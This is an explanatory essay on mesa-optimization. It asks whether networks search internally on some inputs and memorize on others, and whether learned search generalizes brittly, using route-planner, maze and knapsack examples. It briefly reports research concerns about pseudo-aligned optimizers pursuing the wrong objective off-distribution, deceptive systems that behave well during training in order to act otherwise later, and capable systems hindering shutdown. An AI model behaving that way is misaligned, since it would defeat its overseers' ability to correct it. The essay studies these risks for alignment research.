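# Do learned optimizers generalize brittly? Networks that optimize on some inputs and not on others

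## What it means for a network to optimize on one input and not on another

In AI safety, a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained neural network that searches for outputs that score well on some objective. An example would be a chess network that internally compares possible moves before choosing one. Such a network might search on every input or only on inputs that resemble its training data, and this affects what it does in unfamiliar situations.

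A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a chess position, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights. During training, an algorithm called the base optimizer, usually some form of gradient descent, sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far the outputs fall short on a criterion the programmers chose, called the base objective, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, each forward pass uses a fixed amount of computation.

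Training covers only a sample of the inputs a network may later receive. An input is off-distribution if it is unlike those in the sample, as a large maze is for a network trained only on small ones. Many mathematical guarantees about how networks generalize assume that training inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that this assumption fails in practice, if only because the date advances and the world changes with it.

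### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer. It counts a system as an optimizer if the system internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies, with settings of the weights as its candidates. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimizers under this definition either, since they do no such search themselves, even though training has optimized them for low error.

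In a network that does qualify, the criterion by which the internal search ranks its candidates is the internal objective (the paper calls it the mesa-objective). Programmers write the base objective. Nobody writes the internal one, which is whatever training happened to leave in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues express the relation as two nested maximizations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

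Here θ stands for the weights, π for a policy (a rule from inputs to actions) and E for an average. The outer maximization is training, which picks the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. The network performs the inner maximization, choosing its policy to maximize its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the outer expression, so training selects for it only indirectly, through the behaviour it produces. The inner expression also assumes, as the paper states, that the network computes an optimal policy for its objective. Without that assumption, the formula does not determine what the network does on any particular input.

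The definition concerns internal structure and ignores behaviour, a choice Hubinger defended on AXRP. A network that searches and one that contains many heuristics can give identical outputs throughout training and then different ones on new inputs. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, ran mostly on heuristics, with perhaps a little search, even though anyone watching would have said it was trying to win. He could only guess because researchers lacked the tools to check its internals.

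Inspecting a network's internals can also mislead. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, imagined a maze program by an incompetent programmer, with a variable named "utility" that is higher for longer paths and a "maximizer" that actually minimizes. The program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its real objective is the negative of the labelled one, so identifying the objective requires knowing both the scoring rule and what the program does with the scores. The 2019 paper concedes that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to use the term to classify real networks.

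In machine learning, "learned optimizer" can also mean a network that engineers deliberately train to adjust the weights of other networks, in place of a hand-written rule. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimization, and they chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The task in meta-optimization is itself optimization, whereas a mesa-optimizer could arise on any task where internal search happens to help. Calling a network that trains other networks a "trained update rule" avoids confusing the two.

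### Search and heuristics

The definition distinguishes between two ways of giving driving directions. A route planner stores a map with a travel time for each road. Given a start and a destination, it generates candidate routes, adds up the travel times for each, and returns the fastest. A lookup table stores no map, only a route for each pair of addresses that customers asked about last year, and it returns the route listed for the requested pair.

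A route planner and a lookup table of routes can give the same answers to all of last year's requests. Even if someone filled the table by running the planner, so that optimization produced every entry, the table compares no routes when a driver makes a request. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input independently, will never be a mesa-optimizer. If a bridge closes and someone deletes it from the planner's map, the planner returns the best detour, but the table keeps returning routes over the bridge until someone rewrites those entries.

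Heuristics lie between these two. They are learned rules that go from input to output without comparing candidates. "If the destination is across the river, take the ring road" is a heuristic, and it works even for addresses that nobody has asked about. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, as the 2019 paper points out, so training need not produce search there (in the paper's model, more varied tasks favor search). Responding to changed circumstances doesn't require search either. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of guided missiles, which can track a moving target with a simple model of where it is and probably steer by explicit formulae, without comparing flight plans. Its author is unsure how actual missiles work, but a missile could work this way. Success in a new situation is therefore weaker evidence of search than the closed bridge might suggest, because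 a good enough rule can also handle new situations.

Real systems also mix the two. The strongest chess and Go programs that the 2019 paper discusses use learned heuristics to guide a hand-coded tree search, which explores sequences of moves and replies. In a comment under his post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger wrote that a bag of heuristics alone probably would not count as a mesa-optimizer, but heuristics that guide a planning process would.

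### One network, different inputs

Suppose training produces a single network that contains both the planner and the table. The network uses the planner for the city that supplied most of the training requests, and memorized routes for everywhere else. By the 2019 definition, this network is presumably an optimizer, since it contains a search and an objective. But the definition classifies the network as a whole, so a driver can't use it to determine whether a particular route came from comparing routes or from memory.

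Filan raised the human version of this problem on AXRP. He jumps at loud noises, follows his calendar, and sometimes works out how to get food, and he asked whether this makes him a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought it did, though he didn't consider Filan a central example. He said that people clearly search at least sometimes, but that searching before every muscle movement would take far too much computation. Instead, he said, a person may plan carefully now and then to revise the heuristics they follow the rest of the time. This is a sensible answer about Filan as a person, but it doesn't settle whether he was optimizing when he jumped. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) go further in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* and doubt that a yes-or-no classification suits neural networks at all.

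For a single input, it helps to ask three things separately:

1. Does the search procedure run?
2. Does the output depend on it?
3. Does the output score well on the objective that the search uses?

The delivery network can search or not search, and score well or badly, in almost any combination. For example, when a request comes from a small town outside the city, the network runs no search but still scores perfectly, because the route it memorized is also the quickest.

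Finding a search in a network's activations does not establish that the output depends on it. For example, the trip from the depot to the central station came up thousands of times in training. The planner may still work through its candidates on this trip, while a later layer outputs the memorized route instead. Researchers who read the activations would find a complete search, with candidates and travel times, and could easily conclude that it produced the answer. They could correct this mistake by disabling the planner and seeing that the network still outputs the same route. Even this test can mislead if the network has a backup that takes over only when the planner is missing.

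In a city ten times the size, the network's planner still runs and the output depends on it, but the forward pass ends before the search reaches any good routes, so the network returns the best of the few poor routes it found. Robots fail in much the same way. In the comments under Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), a researcher who had worked on such problems observed that robots that plan by search often do badly in new domains, even by the reward their engineers wrote down, because the reward is too hard for the search algorithm to optimize. Common methods for planning a movement improve it by small local steps, and on hard tasks it is difficult to find a decent movement to start from.

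Finally, if a bridge closes in the small town, the memorized route ends at the river, because no search runs there to find another. A driver would get a bad route, as in the oversized city, but the two failures need different fixes. More computation might rescue the search in the oversized city but would not help in the town, where the route is memorized.

An outside observer can see only the score, and only if they already know which objective to score by. Inferring the objective from behaviour is unreliable when the search is poor. The same commenter noted that an observer who mistakes a flawed planner for a perfect one, and looks for the goal that would make its choices optimal, will infer the wrong goal. He did not think the problem hopeless, since people can often tell incompetence from bad intent in each other, and researchers can run experiments, such as training a model a little further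 to see whether the failure goes away.

### Two kinds of robustness

Hubinger (2020) defines capability robustness and objective robustness in terms of a system's behavioural objective, which is the objective it appears from its behaviour to be pursuing. A capability-robust system still performs well on that objective off-distribution, whatever the objective is. An objective-robust system stays directed at the base objective off-distribution, in that if it pursued its behavioural objective perfectly, the result would be acceptable by the standard of the base objective.

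Hubinger's usual example, which he also gave on AXRP, is a network that learns to walk to the exit of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the exit. It then faces larger mazes with the arrow at a random spot in the middle. If it gets lost, it lacks capability robustness. If it efficiently finds the arrow and ignores the exit, its capabilities have carried over but its objective has not. In the small mazes, nobody could have told whether it was seeking the arrow or the exit, because the two were always in the same place.

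Commenters on the 2020 post objected to the definitions. One argued that "performs well" has no clear meaning off-distribution, because no system can do well on every possible change of inputs and the definition does not specify which changes count. Another expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computation, with no sharp divide between the two kinds of robustness. Both objections have some force. The maze case is easy to classify because it has only two candidate goals and an obvious measure of skill.

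Neither kind of robustness requires search. A network could reach the arrow in a large maze with a heuristic as simple as "turn towards green", and it could fail to reach anything while still running a full internal search. A network's competence in a new situation therefore does not show whether it is still optimizing there.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) expect that when inputs change, a mesa-optimizer will pursue its internal objective more robustly than the base objective, because its behaviour "is directly computed according to" the internal objective. This inference holds only if the network still runs its search on the new inputs. If the search stops, the internal objective no longer shapes the output, which comes from whatever heuristics remain.

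Mikulik distinguishes two ways a system can fail. It may simply break in a new situation, or it may competently achieve something other than the base objective. He considers the second more dangerous in general, because a capable enough system might hinder attempts to shut it down, and he adds that for some systems total confusion would be preferable. The delivery network shows a mild version of this. Suppose that the shortest route in the training city was always the quickest, and that the planner learned to minimize distance. If its search breaks in a new city, vans end up in dead ends and the dispatcher hears about it within the hour. If its search keeps working, the vans follow sensible-looking routes through the narrow streets of the old town, but the deliveries arrive late and nobody can see why from the map.

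## The argument that internal optimization comes in degrees and varies with the input

An internal objective guides a network's output only on inputs where the search runs and the output depends on it. Hobbhahn and Peigné expect training to produce a messy stack of heuristics with pieces of search mixed in, and different inputs to use different pieces. They argue that ordinary networks have no separate search module that is either on or off.

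They compare such a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. She has no time to work through a tree of moves and replies, so she relies on heuristics. But she developed those heuristics over years of play, including many games in which she had time to calculate, and her move approximates what a search would have found. With more time she might look a few moves ahead along promising lines and skip the rest.

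The full argument, parts of which other writers share, runs as follows:

1. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps.
2. Within a forward pass, each repetition of a loop needs its own weights.
3. On most tasks, mixed heuristics score as well as a clean search that uses the same amount of computation.
4. Gradient descent favours whatever scores best within the available computation, even if a much shorter program would do the same job.
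5. So training usually produces heuristics with search-like parts, and the input determines which parts come into play.

Hobbhahn and Peigné call a search "clean" if it repeats the same simple step and a programmer could easily write it down. Their standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising moves.

### The limit on steps

A network with forty layers can do at most forty layers of computation in sequence, however hard the input is. Hobbhahn and Peigné conclude that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, very likely cannot run a search of variable length in one pass. They add that if a network with n layers could do only n steps of tree search, it would probably do better with heuristics.

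The knapsack problem, one of their test cases, shows what the limit does. Given items with weights and values, the task is to pack the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. If each item is available in any quantity, an exact method computes the best value V(w) for each limit w, starting with the smallest:

V(w) = max over items i that fit of [ v_i + V(w − w_i) ], and V(w) = 0 if nothing fits

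Here w_i is the weight of item i and v_i its value. Suppose a 6 kg item is worth 9, a 5 kg item is worth 7, and the limit is 10 kg. A natural heuristic takes the item with the most value per kilogram, which is the 6 kg one. That leaves 4 kg unused and scores 9. The exact method compares 9 + V(4) = 9 with 7 + V(5) = 14 and packs two of the 5 kg items.

Each V(w) depends on the values for smaller limits, so this method takes ten rounds for a limit of 10 kg and two hundred for a limit of 200 kg. If one layer can do one round, a forty-layer network has enough layers for the 10 kg problem but not for the 200 kg one. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Peigné's post expected a network to learn the exact method if it had more layers than the maximum weight, and perhaps an approximate version if it had fewer. One of the authors replied that finding the exact method in a trained network would change their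 view quite a bit.

A network with a fixed number of steps therefore can't run long searches, but it can run short ones. The same network might find the best way to pack a small bag but use a rule of thumb for a large one.

The limit also applies only to sequential work. A network can score many candidates in parallel in one layer and pick the best in a later one. Hobbhahn and Peigné themselves say that transformers have aspects of a limited-depth search. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer draw on other parts of its input, can narrow many options to a few. The layers also share a running state, so early layers could simulate actions and later ones evaluate them.

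A network that tests candidates in parallel needs enough units to hold all the results. Suppose it receives a number n of about a billion and must find the whole number k below n^0.7 whose square leaves the largest remainder when divided by n. There are about two million candidates, so testing them all at once would require millions of units.

Recurrent networks and language models that write out their reasoning can get around the limit on steps. A recurrent network feeds its state back through the same layers, so it can repeat a step many times. A language model runs a new forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and later passes can read what earlier ones wrote. It can list several plans, compare them in writing and choose one, even if no single pass contains a search. Hobbhahn and Peigné accept that more recurrent architectures would force them to rethink the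 argument. Many language models now reason at length before they answer, so the limit applies to each pass but not to the whole answer.

### What a loop costs in weights

A programmer can write a step once and have the computer run it a thousand times. A simple feed-forward network can't reuse a step this way, as a commenter on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) pointed out, because each weight acts only once per forward pass. Ten rounds of a search therefore need ten copies of the weights that perform one round. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but within a layer it does so in parallel, so none of these applications uses the result of another. Ten rounds in sequence still take ten sets of weights, and training has to find each set separately.

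Hubinger and colleagues (2019) expected training to favour search partly because a compact search procedure can replace a long list of memorized answers. An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, objects that search is compact only in a language that has loops. It contrasts weights with genes, which act repeatedly over a lifetime, so a single mutation can set up a repeating process. The essay's author withdrew the argument after reading a paper in which small transformers seemed to run gradient descent internally, but then decided that the argument mostly held, because the paper studied simplified transformers trained on very particular problems.

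The essay describes gradient descent as improving one weight at a time, which is misleading. Each update changes all the weights together, although it calculates each change as if the others stayed fixed. Training can build a loop gradually if a single round is useful by itself. For example, a round that improves a rough answer already lowers the error, and a second round can then improve the answer further. A round that only lists candidate routes doesn't lower the error until a later layer scores them. The difficulty of learning loops is therefore a better argument against generating and scoring candidates than against gradual refinement.

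It is also unclear whether copying a search procedure across layers would take up too much of a network's capacity. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and Hobbhahn and Peigné take this to mean that training will pack each layer with many compressed heuristics. A commenter argued instead that if a layer can do so much at once, the network has room for a redundant copy of a search procedure in every layer, especially one that lowers the error on many tasks. One of the authors replied that using the space for something else still seemed more efficient, but was "very uncertain". Neither side offered numbers, and the answer probably depends on how many tasks would share the search.

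### What gradient descent favours

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) accepts that search makes for short programs but argues that this doesn't matter much. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some behaviour, ignores how long the program takes to run. By that standard, bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is an excellent sorting algorithm. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive.

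Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Within those limits, a search uses computation that could have gone to better heuristics, and its short description gives it little or no advantage.

Hubinger had argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that simplicity still matters as networks get larger. As they grow, their error on new data sometimes falls, then rises around the size at which they can just fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Beyond the peak, every network fits the training data, so Hubinger attributes the later improvement to larger networks finding simpler solutions. He regards mesa-optimizers as simple, so he thinks they remain a concern in larger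 networks.

One reply to Hubinger separates two meanings of "simple". A function can be smooth, in that small changes of input cause small changes of output, or it can have a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, while a random walk is smooth but takes a long description. If gradient descent favours smoothness, that is no particular reason to expect search, and may even be a reason against it, because a search can jump from one answer to another. For example, when two routes take almost the same time, one extra minute of traffic can switch the choice. Another commenter noted that double descent disappears if engineers stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving.

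Vendrov acknowledges that his conclusion may not hold in settings such as randomized mazes, where there may be no regularities for heuristics to exploit. Search would then be at little disadvantage, and a preference for simplicity could favor it. He also records two counterarguments from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who argues that general-purpose heuristics exist and that search has a recursive structure. Both suggest that a network could reuse much of the same search machinery across problems, which would make that machinery more worthwhile.

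### Tasks that resist heuristics

Go offers some evidence of how far a network can get without a clean search. Hobbhahn and Peigné cite a rating of 3055 on the Elo scale of playing strength for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, with its external tree search switched off. They add that this does not show how the network chooses its moves, since it could be simulating some of them internally. The network also learned by imitating the results of a tree search, much as a table of routes can be filled in by running a route planner.

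Heuristics might fail in a game based on a hash function. A hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles a text so thoroughly that changing one letter produces an unrelated result. Two players start with an empty string and take turns adding an A or a B, replacing the string with its hash after each turn. Player 1 wins if the first binary digit of the hash after ten turns is 1. A player can't tell from a position who is winning without working through the possible continuations, and at the start there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them.

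Even in this game, a network could use memory instead of search. The game always starts from the same string, so there are only 1,023 positions in which anyone has to move, and a table could hold the right move for each. The table would not work if the starting string were random, but a network still might not learn to search, and might play badly instead. Each hash takes at least 64 rounds of mixing, so following one line of play to the end takes at least 640 rounds in sequence, far more than a typical network's layers could carry out step by step. The game shows that some conceivable tasks need more than heuristics. Someone who believes that heuristics are enough for realistic tasks can accept this, but then has to say which tasks are realistic.

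### Partial search and remembered search

How much people rely on search depends on their practice and the difficulty of the problem. Someone new to a kind of logic puzzle tries moves and backtracks. After a few dozen puzzles, they often see the solution immediately, but they return to trial and error when the puzzles get harder. If networks behave similarly, a network could search on one input and recall an answer on the next, using the same weights.

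The grandmaster comparison blurs this difference. Hobbhahn and Peigné write that she is not optimizing during her one second, even though her move approximates the result of optimization. Yet they hold that current transformers already do some mesa-optimization, with GPT-2 doing a little, GPT-3 more and GPT-4 still more. They infer this progression from their argument and offer no measurements. A network might compare a few candidates and stop early, or it might compare none and reproduce what past comparisons would have found. Like the route planner and the lookup table, the two methods give the same answers in familiar positions but may differ in unfamiliar ones.

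Hobbhahn and Peigné made several predictions that could count against them:

- Networks trained on small knapsack problems will not rediscover the recursive or table-filling solutions, and will use heuristics that resemble parts of them.
- The same will hold for networks trained to solve mazes or play chess.
- A general-purpose model like GPT-3 will not call an internal optimizer when it plays chess.
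- Such a model will use different circuits (groups of components that together do a job) for chess and for Go, even though tree search could serve for both.

They suggest testing the last prediction by giving a model symmetrical settings and checking where its internal activity diverges. Separate circuits would only weakly support their view, because a network could contain two clean searches, one for each game. A single search procedure for both games would be strong evidence against it. The knapsack prediction is easier to test. A network that used the exact method would have to compute V(1), V(2) and so on, and researchers could look for those values with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. For chess, researchers have since examined the internals of trained networks directly.

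### Policies that switch between heuristics

If a network uses different parts for different inputs, something in it has to select which parts to use. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a policy that consists almost entirely of this kind of selection. It classifies the current situation and performs the actions stored for that class.

The post's example is a simulated lunar lander. In training the landing pad is always red, but its defining feature is a pair of flags. If red ground lies to the left, the lander runs its left thruster at 45% and its right at 50%. If red lies to the right, it does the reverse, and if red is directly below, it runs both at 35%. Given a blue pad and a red crater, these rules guide the lander competently into the crater. The network that follows the green arrow in the maze and ignores the exit fails in the same way, but the lander does no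 search.

The post then extends the idea to much more capable systems. Some of the stored actions could be complex subroutines, such as ones for proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris, and some of those could use search. The outer layer would still be a switch that could pick the wrong case.

Hubinger replied that such a system is just an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch. He saw nothing unnatural in a piecewise objective, and expected that researchers could read a fixed switch fairly easily. He worried more about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the system's own optimization, as seems to happen in people. The post's author answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if tails. One can write down an objective that this person maximizes, but the two instructions describe the person better.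 By the same method, one could say that a calculator maximizes the probability of printing whatever its program prints.

Hubinger's description fits a system when it searches, because a search has to score its candidates against some objective. The description adds nothing when the system performs a stored action, because it has no candidates to score. A network can search on some inputs and perform stored actions on others, so it may have an internal objective on only some inputs.

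The switch can also fail while the planner still works. Suppose the delivery network, which plans routes in the city and recalls memorized ones elsewhere, learned to recognize the city by the first digit of the postcode. When the city adds a district with a different digit, the network answers requests from there with memorized routes, even though the planner would have handled them well.

### Selection and control

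Part of the disagreement over how much networks search is about what "search" means. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many candidates and keep the best, while a control process gets only one attempt and has to adjust as it goes. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates this with two ways to find a target. A heat-seeking missile uses control, continually turning towards more heat. Someone who could teleport anywhere and back could use selection, visiting many places before choosing one. The categories can overlap, since a chess program has to play each game well as it goes but picks each move by selection.

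Vendrov uses "search" to mean selection, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A thermostat, which switches the heating by comparing the current temperature with the desired one, is at the bottom of this scale. His argument gives no reason to doubt that training produces sophisticated controllers, which can represent goals and act on them. He suspects, on intuition, that search is more brittle than control at a given level of capability and more likely to generalize catastrophically.

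Wentworth defines search more broadly, as general problem solving. Under this definition, a system searches if it can find good solutions to a wide range of problems, whether or not it lists alternatives, so any generally capable learner counts as searching. People solve most hard problems by breaking them into parts and finding analogies, and rarely by running through complete solutions, so the broad definition includes problem solving that a count of candidate solutions would miss.

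That makes it almost certain that highly capable networks will search, but it is weaker evidence of what they do on a particular input. A system can solve many kinds of problems without ranking its options by one fixed objective. It can also adapt without selecting among candidates. For example, a thermostat that tracks how quickly a house loses heat will adjust to a new house without comparing plans. The concern about internal objectives applies most directly to selection, which involves candidates and scores that researchers can try to locate.

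### A measure of degree

Suppose researchers have located the part of a network that appears to search. They can run the network on an input x and record its score, S(x). They can then disable the search part, which researchers call ablation, and record the new score, A(x). The fraction of the score that disappears is

D(x) = (S(x) − A(x)) / S(x)

The delivery network again serves as an example, with invented scores between 0 and 1. On an unusual trip across the city, ablation lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.40, so D = 0.55 / 0.95, or about 0.58. The network also has a memorized route from the depot to the central station, and on that trip ablation lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.93, so D is about 0.02. The weights and the ablated part are the same in both cases, so the difference in D comes from the input.

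A backup circuit that takes over when the planner is missing makes D too low. If the backup finds a route for the unusual trip that scores 0.90, D is (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.95, or about 0.05, even though the network's original answer came from the planner. Researchers could also disable the backup, if they can find it. Or they could leave the planner running but replace its result with the result from a different request. A backup that reacts only to a missing planner should then stay inactive, and if the network returns the route for the other request, its output depends on the planner.

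D can also be too high, because components often do more than one job. Disabling the planner might also damage the network's ability to read addresses. Ablating other parts of similar size gives some idea of how much of D comes from general damage. Researchers should also check whether the output changed, because D is zero if the network replaces one route with an equally good one.

D is negative when the network scores higher without the search. In the maze with the misplaced green arrow, a network that searches for the arrow might score 0.10 at reaching the exit, and 0.30 if ablation leaves it wandering, which makes D −2. The search matters a great deal on this input, but it works against the objective the researchers are scoring. If they scored the same two runs by how quickly the network reaches the arrow, D would probably be positive. To use the measure, researchers therefore have to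 choose an objective as well as locate the search. S(x) also has to be above zero.

### Comparing easy and hard inputs

Locating a search inside a network is difficult, so one proposal is to detect it from the network's behavior, by comparing its error on easy inputs with its error on hard inputs that seem to require optimization. A network that has learned an optimization algorithm might do about equally well on both, while one that relies on heuristics should do worse on the hard inputs.

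Suppose a network is given the coefficients of a polynomial and has to return the point between 0 and 1 where the polynomial is highest. If the polynomial is a downward-opening quadratic, ax² + bx + c, with its peak inside the interval, the network only needs the formula −b/(2a). A polynomial of degree ten can have several peaks of similar height, and the obvious way to find the highest is to compare them. A network that has learned only simple formulas would do well on quadratics and badly on the rest.

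But a network that does search can show the same pattern, because hard inputs tend to need longer searches, which may not fit in a forward pass, as with the oversized city. A network can also score equally well on easy and hard inputs without searching, either because it memorized the hard ones or because it learned a rule that covers them. The test also measures performance on the researchers' objective, so a network that searches competently for something else would appear to fail.

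A refinement would be to examine the whole distribution of errors. If a network generates n candidates and keeps the best, its error should be distributed like the smallest of n random draws, which may have a recognizable shape. But this method would fail if, for example, the errors of single candidates follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of an error above t is e^(−λt). If the draws are independent, the chance that all n candidates have errors above t is e^(−nλt). That is also an exponential distribution, so the network would look like an ordinary one whose average error is n times smaller.

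Researchers can learn more by also varying the amount of computation, for example by giving a recurrent network, or a language model that writes out its reasoning, more steps on the same input. If the extra steps help on hard inputs and make no difference on easy ones, the network may have been running a search that stopped too early, or it may have been gradually refining a single answer. Once researchers have a candidate for the part that searches, ablating it can help distinguish these explanations. If the network uses search on hard inputs and memory on easy ones, D(x) should rise with difficulty, at least until the inputs become too hard for the search to finish.

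## From brittle neural networks to brittle search

A search may fail because an input is hard, and it may also fail because the input is unfamiliar. This second possibility leads to a simple argument that learned optimizers should be brittle, meaning that they work on inputs like those in training and fail after changes that should not matter:

1. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights according to its results on training inputs, so it constrains the network's behaviour on other inputs only indirectly.
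2. Ordinary networks often fail on inputs slightly outside their training data.
3. A learned search procedure consists of weights that the same process has set.
4. So a learned search should often fail on such inputs too.

If the argument is right, a network with the wrong internal objective may be less dangerous than it seems. The wrong objective matters most in situations unlike training, where the network's search for ways to achieve it would work badly.

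The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises, because a network can fail on an input while its search works perfectly. Suppose the delivery network misreads an unusual address, and its planner then finds the quickest route to the wrong street. The fault is in the part that reads addresses. Evidence that networks fail off-distribution shows that some part of them fails, but not whether that part is the search.

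### How ordinary networks fail

The best-known failures are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. Researchers have known about them since at least 2014. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that even image classifiers that match or surpass people in some contexts remain vulnerable. Training a classifier on altered images helps somewhat, but it takes a lot of computation.

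Another common failure is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them does well on photographs of farms but fails on a cow at the beach. The lunar lander that steered by the colour of the ground had also learned a shortcut. Adversarial examples are more troubling, since they show that a network's rule can be wrong even on inputs almost identical to ones it handles correctly.

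A network's average results do little to predict how it will perform against someone looking for its weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports on agents that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained specifically to beat them. The paper attributes the difference to the more robust agent's search. This is slight evidence against the argument from brittleness, though the researchers ran the attack only once per agent.

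### Whether a learned optimizer fails in a special way

In July 2020, a reader of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues asked what it added to the well-known fact that machine learning can fail outside its training data. The paper is largely about pseudo-alignment, its term for a learned optimizer whose internal objective agrees with the base objective in training but not elsewhere. In one example, similar to the maze with the green arrow, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may competently walk to other red objects once the doors are blue.

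The reader called this a textbook generalization failure that doesn't require search, because a simple classifier trained on red doors would also apply its rule perfectly to the new mazes and pick out the wrong things. The reader saw something new only in deception, where a system behaves well in training in order to pursue something else later.

One of the paper's authors largely agreed, describing the paper as a close study of one subset of robustness problems. Cases where only the objective fails to generalize are a narrower class of robustness problem, and pseudo-aligned optimizers are narrower still. He thought the problems became more worrying as the class narrowed. Another commenter replied that the paper's main contribution was to draw attention to cases where capabilities generalize but objectives do not. This commenter said that robustness researchers had not been separating the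 two, but admitted that the line between them is blurry.

Demski answered with his distinction between selection, where a network searches internally, and control, where it reliably steers the world in some direction. A network that searches is computing something coherent, which an ordinary misfiring classifier may not be. One that steers has more impact than most generalization failures. He thought networks that do both deserved particular attention, because the machinery for complex planning would also help a network steer.

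None of these replies gives a reason to think that learned search is exempt from ordinary generalization failure. They mostly explain why it would be worse if the search kept working. The reader's point therefore gives the argument from brittleness some support, because if learned optimizers fail as other networks do, what researchers know about other networks applies to them. But the red-door classifier shows that a network can carry a learned rule intact into a new setting, so a network can fail to generalize without breaking down.

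### The case for search in new situations

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to expect search to do better than heuristics on unfamiliar inputs. Training has to settle on a heuristic in advance that suits every instance the network meets. A search picks an action for each instance when it arrives, so it can adapt to a new one immediately, as the route planner did when the bridge closed. The paper compares plants with animals. Evolution has to tune plants' responses directly, so plants stay simple, while animals have nervous systems that let them work out how to respond to their current situation.

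The paper turns this into a small model. An environment consists of N different instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. The model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates that remain. Picking the best of 32 options takes 5 bits, and picking the best of about a million takes 20. Training then settles on the amount of search

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ]

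The terms are as follows:

- P is the total optimization that the base optimizer does, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization that the network itself does on each instance.
- f(x) is the part of P that training has to spend to produce a network capable of x bits of search.
- (P − f(x))/N is what remains for tuning the network's ready-made responses, divided among the N instances.

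Only the tuning is divided by N. The network can apply its whole search to the current instance, so x counts in full each time.

Suppose P is 1000 and f(x) is x², so that each additional bit of search uses more of P than the last. The expression is largest when its slope, 1 − 2x/N, is zero, so x* = N/2. With 10 instances, the best choice is 5 bits of search. That uses 25 of the 1000, and the remaining 975 give each instance 97.5 bits of tuning, for a total of 102.5. Without search, each instance would get 100. With 40 instances, the best choice is 20 bits of search, and each instance also gets 15 bits of tuning, for a total of 35, compared with 25 without search. As the environment becomes more varied, each instance gets less tuning and search supplies a larger share of the total.

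Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and commenters on the paper questioned some of them. One did not see how to count bits for gradient descent, since it is unclear how many times gradient descent halves the space of possible weights. Another objected to the assumption that f does not depend on N, which the paper justified by saying that optimization is a general procedure that looks the same in any environment. The commenter thought this was false of any realistic optimizer, because real ones save effort by building in knowledge of their problems. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way streets is easy if no route can lead back to where it started, but hard in general. One co-author conceded that f would vary, but expected it to vary less than the amount of optimization each environment requires. The commenter had the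 opposite intuition, and neither had data.

This objection matters for brittleness because a search with knowledge of the training problems built into it may stop working when that knowledge no longer holds. For example, a planner trained on streets without loops might never check whether it has visited a junction before. In a city with loops, it could then waste all its steps going round the same block.

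### What a search has to judge

In the model, all x bits of search are useful on every instance. Off-distribution, only a fraction g of them might be useful. A trained update rule that fails on new problems would have a small g.

Suppose the 40 instances change in a way that harms the search but leaves the tuned responses intact. The network with search then gets 15 + 20g bits per instance, against 25 for the network without it, so search helps only if g is above one half. With 10 instances the comparison is 97.5 + 5g against 100, and the threshold is the same because the model uses x² for the cost. An entirely new instance, however, requires a policy unlike any of the others by the model's assumption, so the tuned responses contribute nothing and the network with search does better for any g above zero.

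So a brittle search can still do better than heuristics that are more brittle. The argument from brittleness is a reason to expect g to be less than one, but to predict which network does better, we would also have to know how much of the tuning survives.

A commenter on the 2019 paper explained why g might be small. Search generalizes well only if the system can accurately tell which options it has, what each would lead to, and how good the result would be. The commenter thought it "extremely unclear" whether a learned optimizer could do all of this well enough. For example, a delivery planner has to know which roads are open, how long each will take, and how much a late parcel matters. If it is wrong about any of these, comparing more routes may not help.

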